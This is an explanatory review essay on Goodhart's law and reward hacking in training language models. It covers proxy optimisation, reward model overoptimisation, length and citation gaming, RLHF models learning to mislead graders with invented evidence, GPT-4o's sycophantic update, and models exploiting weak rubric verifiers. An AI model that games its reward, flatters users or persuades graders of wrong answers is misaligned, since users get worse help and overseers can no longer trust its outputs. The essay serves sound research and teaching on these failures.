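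These figures don't apply to every kind of goal. For the heavy-tailed interview in the table, the formula gives a limit of 87%, but average quality keeps rising until only about a tenth of applicants pass, because quality has no maximum in that case. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, where both true value and error follow power laws, the harm begins only when the principal selects about one candidate in four million. If very large true values are more common than very large errors, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1. A company looking for the rare applicant who is worth a hundred others may therefore benefit from being very selective.

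El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender system whose designers underestimated how much its recommendations would change what users want. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true score. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while another version had a true score of 56,539. They regard this as suggestive rather than compelling evidence because the model is very simple.

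### Errors that depend on quality

Most of these results assume that error is independent of true value, which is often unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues show how much this assumption matters with an example. Suppose an interview measures very good and very bad applicants perfectly, but adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 to the score of everyone within one standard deviation of average. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But an applicant who scores 10 is almost certainly a middling one who was extraordinarily lucky, because a true quality of 10 is far rarer than that much luck.

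As the company raises the threshold, the expected quality of those who pass levels off at 1. (The limit is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues give it, because the better applicants in the middling group need slightly less luck to pass.) If the error were independent and light-tailed, expected quality would grow without limit.

When a proxy's error depends on the true value, selecting on the proxy can also produce outcomes much worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true value, but extreme errors are most common for the worst outcomes. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and includes a case where true value shrinks towards zero, faster when the error's tail is lighter. Knowing how heavy the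 tail is therefore isn't enough to predict whether a proxy is safe to optimise.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open-source reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 passages written by a chat model. One set of results was ambiguous, but the scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, though a sample of this size could easily miss very rare errors. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, more optimisation should keep improving the answers, but other researchers have measured a decline. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on quality.

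### A rare output with a high score

A proxy can also fail without any random error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a language model has only three possible outputs for some prompt. The proxy is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, such as a confident tone.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy |
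|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly, and its correlation with true quality is about 0.88. The hack is the worst output and has the highest proxy score, but it is so rare that it hardly affects the correlation. Someone who checked 20 random outputs by hand would have a two-in-three chance of not seeing it.

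A simple way to optimise the proxy is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes *n* outputs and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The program keeps a hack if there is at least one among the samples, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It keeps a mediocre output only if all the samples are mediocre, which has a probability of 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise it keeps a good one. The expected true quality is therefore

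0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| Samples (*n*) | Chance of keeping a mediocre output | Chance of keeping a hack | Average proxy | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 24% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 6% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.3% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Each extra sample lowers the chance that every output is mediocre but raises the chance that one is a hack. At first the benefit is larger, because the chance of having only mediocre outputs roughly halves with each sample. By the eighth sample that chance is close to zero, so further samples do little except raise the risk of a hack. True quality peaks at *n* = 4 and is below its starting level from *n* = 19 onwards. Most of the damage comes from replacing good outputs with hacks. Each replacement raises the proxy by 0.02 but lowers true quality by 0.5.

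Gans's own version of the example uses training instead of sampling. Training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(*r*/*λ*), where *r* is its proxy score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller *λ* means more optimisation pressure. As with sampling, true quality first rises, from 0.74 to 0.82 at *λ* = 0.1 and 0.85 at *λ* = 0.02, then falls to 0.55 at *λ* = 0.005. As *λ* approaches zero, the model produces only hacks and true quality falls to 0.4.

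This is extremal Goodhart, since the proxy fails only on an output that was rare before optimisation. The proxy here correlates more strongly with quality than the interview score with normally distributed error did, yet stricter selection always helped in the interview case. A principal who knows only the correlation can't tell which situation they are in.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be good enough to rule out this kind of failure. In their terms, a *policy* is a rule for what a system does in each situation, and it is *stochastic* if it can leave some choices to chance. Let *J*₁(*π*) and *J*₂(*π*) be the expected totals that a policy *π* earns under two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true reward. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies *π* and *π*′ for which

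*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′).

In other words, switching from one policy to the other can improve the proxy and make the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the pair is unhackable despite the proxy leaving out the kitchen, because any choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy than another is at least as good for the owner.

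This changes once the robot can act at random. The proxy gives a value of 1 to a policy that cleans only the attic, and 0.9 to a policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. To the owner, these policies are worth 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, any two reward functions are hackable in this way unless they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

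The argument is simplest if a policy can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two other policies. Suppose a proxy and a true reward form an unhackable pair, and neither is constant. Then some policy *B* is best by both rewards, and some policy *W* is worst by both. A mixture that follows *B* with probability *p* and *W* otherwise can have any value between theirs, depending on *p*. Any other policy *π* has the same proxy reward as the mixture with some probability *a*, and the same true reward as the mixture with some probability *b*. If *a* and *b* were different, the mixture with a probability halfway between them would be better than *π* by one reward and worse by the other, which would make the pair hackable. So *a* and *b* are equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

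The result still holds when the policies are limited to those that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or to those that almost never act at random. But with a finite set of policies, such as all those that never act at random, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will almost always be hackable with respect to broader human values, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition.

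The definition is strict partly because it treats both directions of disagreement alike. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover that policy. The definition also ignores how large the disagreement is and whether optimisation would lead from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they cite other researchers' experiments in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

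*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds that knowing a pair is hackable isn't enough to tell whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. For example, every policy that maximises the robot's attic-only proxy always cleans the attic, so the owner gets at least one clean room and is better off than with no robot, even though the pair is hackable.

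*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the unhackability standard too restrictive and proposes a definition based on a reference policy. A system hacks a correlated proxy if it does better than the reference policy on the proxy but worse on the true reward. If the model's ordinary outputs are the reference, best-of-100 sampling in Gans's example counts as reward hacking. Marklund and colleagues object that the reference policy may be very good, so doing worse than it isn't necessarily harmful. A single reference point also can't distinguish a slight loss from a disaster.

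Marklund and colleagues propose two reference points instead. The *baseline value* is how good things would be if nobody deployed the system, and anything worse counts as harm. The *orthogonal value* is how good things would be if events had no connection to what people want, as in a computer-game city whose blocks someone has rearranged at random. They measure how catastrophic a result is by how far it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. In their small worked example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 would be halfway to losing everything people had built up. If a robot knocks over a vase, the result is also below the baseline, but only slightly.

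## Training on approval and why the results look better than they are

Developers train most chatbots on a correlated proxy, human approval, as predicted by a reward model. A grader with only a few minutes can't verify every claim, so they rely on signs of quality such as detail, a confident tone, a clear layout and references. This is reasonable, because better answers usually have more of these signs. But some signs are much easier to produce than the quality they normally indicate. A model can add a legal citation in a few words, whereas getting the law right requires working through the case.

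### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it starts with people comparing answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open-source reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These choices may well have been sensible, since a list suits some questions.

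The reward model turns the choices into scores. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. A reward model that could see only whether an answer used a list would fit the 65.5% by giving lists a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. Graders may have picked the lists because they were better organised, but the bonus goes to any list. A real reward model detects much more than layout, but it still has trouble separating a sign from whatever made people like the answer.

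Training then amplifies the bonus. By Gans's formula, e^(*r*/*λ*), a bonus of 0.64 multiplies the odds of using a list by about 600 if *λ* = 0.1. If one answer in five used a list before training, more than 99% would afterwards, even though people preferred lists only about two times in three. This assumes that lists made no other difference to the score.

Models also tend to learn easily produced signs of quality first, because training can only reinforce what a model already does. Even before RLHF, a model sometimes writes a longer answer or opens with a compliment, but it may almost never solve a hard problem. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the term "survivor features" for traits such as wordiness that still affect the score after a reward model has compressed many criteria into one number. They argue that training favours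 these traits because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested whether reward models overrate such signs. They had a language model rewrite answers to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature. In one pair, a plain remark about exercise and blood pressure became a claim that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". They tested five features with 100 pairs each, and three people judged every pair. The reward models' choices went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, more than half the time for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% of the time for lists. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people did so in about half. Some of the superficiality therefore comes from the models that stand in for human judges.

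### How long the true score keeps rising

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation against a proxy continues. The experiment needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the *gold score*, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and used them as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

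They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from where they started. For best-of-*n* sampling it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 6 for *n* = 1,000. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

- Best-of-*n* sampling: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
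- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The constant *α* describes the early gain, and *β* describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. With both best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. With best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

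Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so the language model could gain more before the gold score fell. If *β* halves and *α* stays the same, the best-of-*n* peak is twice as high and occurs at twice the distance. For example, the peak might move from *d* = 1.5, which means choosing the best of about 25 answers, to *d* = 3, which means choosing the best of about 22,000. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher score and gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model was no better than stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

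They also used the shape of the curve to infer why the proxy failed. Independent, normally distributed errors would not have made the gold score fall. Heavy-tailed errors could have, but Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart, because optimised answers are unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

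*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge of quality, the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score the language model could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* different answers, so the best possible use of the data is to find the highest of 2*M* draws from a bell curve, and the expected value of that draw grows very slowly as *M* increases.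 For the smallest proxy, ln *M* fitted about as well as √(ln *M*), so the exact formula is uncertain, but with either one, each further gain takes many times more data.

A gold reward model can't reveal mistakes that people make when they judge answers. These experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up doesn't measure a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. In an earlier experiment they cite, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to *appear* to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on feedback from the same fooled graders would have given the hand a high score.

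### Length, citations and missing answers

Length is one of the easiest signs to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of comparisons. On WebGPT, a set of people's judgements of long answers to questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers then compared scores within narrow length bands to see how much of the higher reward came from length alone. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on a set of technical questions.

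Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model's WebGPT answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. Length alone doesn't seem to explain this result. The length-trained answers averaged 118 tokens, and picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer text but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving too far from the original model ruled out repetitive padding and encouraged more descriptive answers, so the length reward may have improved the content by accident. The AI judges may also have favoured longer answers.

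The reward model itself gives clearer evidence. Trained normally, it predicted 61.5% of people's choices on WebGPT. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers didn't win more often, this fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some of the preference for length is justified, though. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and sometimes ask for them.

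*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which the reward was based entirely on signs of quality. Sahoo and Shenk trained an 8-billion-parameter model on legal questions, using a formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words. No person graded the answers, and the formula gave no credit for correctness. They tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
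|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Responses that gave a yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Accuracy collapsed because the model mostly stopped giving an answer, and the study doesn't show that its legal reasoning got worse. The 65.7% figure is based on about 35 answers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 79%. The model had to put its answer on the last line, and the software cut off every response at 256 tokens, but the formula kept rewarding length beyond that limit, so the model may have run out of space before answering. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this and say that a test with a higher limit would settle it. They also trained the model only once.

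The researchers had designed a score to flag answers that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length, and after training it was near its maximum for nearly every answer. They also extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses to a smaller set of 84 questions. One of them, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. All 12 passed an automatic format check, but only a search of a case database could establish which cases existed.

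### People who approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human graders to test whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to grade each answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to grade each one.

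The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, and the other on people's judgements of arguments in this task. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because graders in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

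| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Graders' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The graders spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540), so they were not getting lazy. The trained model's arguments contradicted themselves less often and used more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the graders wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the graders' own tests caught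 only the original's mistake.

Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training practices. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage. When they ran the code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

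Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences, this time giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no reward hacking. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, the version with task-specific judgements or the programming experiment, whose code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

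In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers say that many training systems cut off long texts, and that they withheld the passage to imitate graders who have no time to check it. Some grading does work this way, but the original paper should have mentioned that the passage was withheld. The measurements of people are still evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, but they are weak evidence that this happens when the model has the information it needs and the reward model can check the answer against it.

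### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues accept that approval from users, rather than from paid graders, has misled developers in practice. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user *sycophancy*.

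OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company did not publish an experiment that separated their effects, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

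The checks before release had the same weakness as the new reward. In a small user trial, ratings and usage suggested that people liked the model. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on OpenAI's community forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Such feedback can mislead because a person who has just been complimented may well give a thumbs-up to advice they will later regret.

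Sycophancy can increase in this way even if only a small part of the reward favours it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) aims to trace the effect from biased comparisons to the trained model. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises it, the basic condition for the increase is a positive covariance between agreeing with the user and the learned reward. When optimisation is slight, this means that answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that don't, even if some of them score poorly.

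### When approval is a good guide

Approval works best when graders can tell good answers from bad ones and the model is able to produce good ones. A simple calculation shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a model's answer is right with probability *s*, and a grader approves right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. The model's average approval is then

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

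Suppose a model answers a fraction *s* of questions correctly, and a grader approves a fraction *a* of its right answers and *b* of its wrong ones. Raising the model's accuracy by ten percentage points increases overall approval by 10(*a* − *b*) points. Making its wrong answers convincing enough to be approved ten points more often increases overall approval by 10(1 − *s*) points, which is 5 points if the model is right half the time. Greater accuracy adds 8.5 points with a careful grader who approves 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, but only 1 point with a hurried grader who approves 60% and 50%. Training with the hurried grader therefore rewards persuasion much more than accuracy.

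This fits Chandna and colleagues' results. When most of the passage was missing, the model had little chance of becoming more accurate, and a reward model without the passage could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the full text greatly reduced both problems, and accuracy rose. Approval is therefore least reliable on tasks that are hard for the model to do and hard for the grader to check.

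More time should help graders tell right answers from wrong ones. In Wen and colleagues' study, graders had three minutes to judge answers about passages of roughly 3,700 words, several times more than most people can read in that time. Even before the model was trained on approval, they were wrong over 40% of the time, and guessing would have made them wrong about half the time. The dataset's correct answers came from small groups of people with no time limit. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for those answers directly, it became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes fooled graders far less often. But they didn't vary the graders' time or skill, so their study can't show how much of either would be enough. Skill matters because extra time is little use to someone who can't recognise a subtle bug or a misread precedent, even with explicit criteria.

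Hiring more graders of the same kind helps only if they make different mistakes. If three people each have an independent 30% chance of misjudging an answer, their majority verdict is wrong 21.6% of the time. If the same deadline pushes all three towards the same mistake, the majority verdict is still wrong 30% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that shared working conditions can bias graders in the same direction, and that the usual quality check, measuring how often graders agree, won't remove this bias.

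Some answers need little checking because the person asking is the best judge of them. Someone who wants a funnier wedding speech or a warmer email can tell almost at once whether they like the result. Even then, a quick rating shows whether the speech made them laugh at their desk more reliably than it predicts whether the guests will find it funny.

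## Written lists of criteria as a training target

A thumbs-up records an overall judgement of an answer without the reasons for it. A rubric is an attempt to write those reasons down in advance. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists among the advantages of rubrics that people can see why an answer scored well and can change what the training rewards. Rubrics are also the most direct current attempt to state what makes an answer good, so they are a fair test of how fully a written description can capture it.

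### From a checklist to a reward

Each question usually has its own rubric. A language model acts as the verifier and marks each criterion *k* as satisfied (*g*ₖ = 1) or not (*g*ₖ = 0). The reward is the weighted sum of these marks, divided by the total weight:

(*w*₁*g*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ),

which lies between 0 and 1. Some criteria describe things to avoid, and an answer earns their weight by avoiding them. During training the model doesn't see the rubric. It writes a group of answers to each question, often 16, and the algorithm makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

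*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. The rubric is for grading answers to a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The table adapts seven of the rubric's 16 criteria, with invented weights, and applies them to two invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
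|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1 to 4 years as the most common age | 5 | yes | yes |
| Gives 2 to 3 years as the peak | 3 | yes | yes |
| Gives the wider range, about 6 months to 5 or 6 years | 2 | yes | yes |
| Has a section titled "Upper Age Limit" | 2 | no | yes |
| Has a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors | 2 | no | yes |
| Contains the phrase "ligament laxity" | 1 | no | yes |
| States the age range briefly and directly | 3 | yes | no |

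The short answer is one sentence with the three age ranges, and it scores 13 out of 18 points, or 0.72. The long answer starts with several paragraphs of anatomy and includes wrong advice to parents, that a child who won't move the arm can wait a week to see a doctor. It scores 15 points, or 0.83. No criterion covers the bad advice, so it doesn't lower the score, and training would favour the long answer.

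### Errors by the verifier

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied two ways this kind of training can fail. The verifier may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't satisfy, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies, the *reference judges*, graded the results but had no influence on the training.

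Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share, by weight, of the criteria the verifier had just begun to credit all three reference judges rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier, the share rose about as much as it had for the smaller model.

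The rise in the share is better evidence of reward hacking than its level, because answers vary from one check to the next and some wrong credits will look new even if the model has learned nothing. The share can also rise simply because the model has run out of real improvements to make. But the medical model did eventually get worse. Its score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the weak verifier's reward kept climbing. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

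The weak verifier had looked passable on ordinary answers. It agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, compared with 92% for the strong verifier. During training, the model learned to exploit the weak verifier's remaining mistakes. The remaining errors under the strong verifier are harder to interpret. In a separate comparison with human experts, it did about as well as the individual reference judges, so some of the credit those judges rejected may have been correct.

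Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some of them, for example by naming a drug but not its maximum dose. The verifier's instructions told it to require every part.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The verifier credits something that the answer never states, or accepts a claim without the explanation that the criterion requires.
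- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer covers the right topic or a related idea, but doesn't make the specific claim.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of a verifier accepting implied content. A patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier gives it credit for asking.

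They also tested this directly by taking 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion and having another model delete everything that satisfied it. When GPT-4o-mini graded the edited answers, it still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. So a model can often earn the credit without doing what the criterion requires.

Real verifiers have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which ones a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore built a test environment where they give the verifier a known bias and watch for when the model starts to exploit it.

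### Errors in the rubric

A perfect verifier would not have saved the parents in the example from bad advice. To look for this second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong verifier and had the reference judges compare its answers with those of the original model. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

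| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Overall quality fell even with the strong verifier, but with the weak one it fell about twice as much in medicine and five times as much in science.

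The "rubric-free" judges also had criteria. Their instructions listed the first five qualities in the table, emphasized factual correctness, and called for scoring a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. These criteria probably widened the original model's lead. The result still means something, because a patient would also want a correct and readable answer, but 78.4% is not a neutral measure of how much worse the trained model had become.

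The likely cause is that most rubrics reward what an answer contains. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can make a fairly complete list of facts to include, but they can't list every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

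Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. This makes sense, since a model that can't see the list is safest mentioning whatever might be on it. The number of false claims rose with the number of criteria met, but the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many criteria were met. Longer answers seem to have contained more mistakes mostly because they contained more claims.

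The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench questions. The rubric-free judges preferred the original model in about 57% of the comparisons where both kinds of judging gave a clear result. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid. But those rubrics can't explain the rubric-free verdicts, because the model never trained on them and the judges didn't see them. The questions themselves are a more likely reason, and the answers to them grew less in length. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest changing the rubrics to test their explanation.

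*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports experiments of that kind on a model with 4 billion parameters. It measures *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and *appropriateness*, the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that weren't used in training. These criteria include whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The verifier and the judge were both language models.

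| What the training rewarded | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same sum with a shorter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same sum plus one criterion on staying relevant | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Groups of the same criteria, each group all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark from a verifier that reads the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
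| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups plus the criterion on staying relevant | 35.3 | 43.1 |

The model trained on the ordinary sum answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The paper attributes this mostly to the sum, which lets easy points make up for a missed decision. Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to see how the reward would change. Naming an extra checklist item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

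The table supports both explanations. Grouping the criteria recovered almost nine points of appropriateness without changing their wording, so summing the criteria matters. Adding the one missing criterion to the ordinary sum recovered eight points, so omissions matter too. No version trained with a reward returned to the original model's 54.1, although that model's short answers also covered less. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same collection, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3.

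Outside medicine, appropriateness on a broader measure fell by 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The science result depends on the judge. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model in about 1% of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. DeepSeek seems to have weighted the extra completeness more heavily than the extra length.

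### Changing which criteria count

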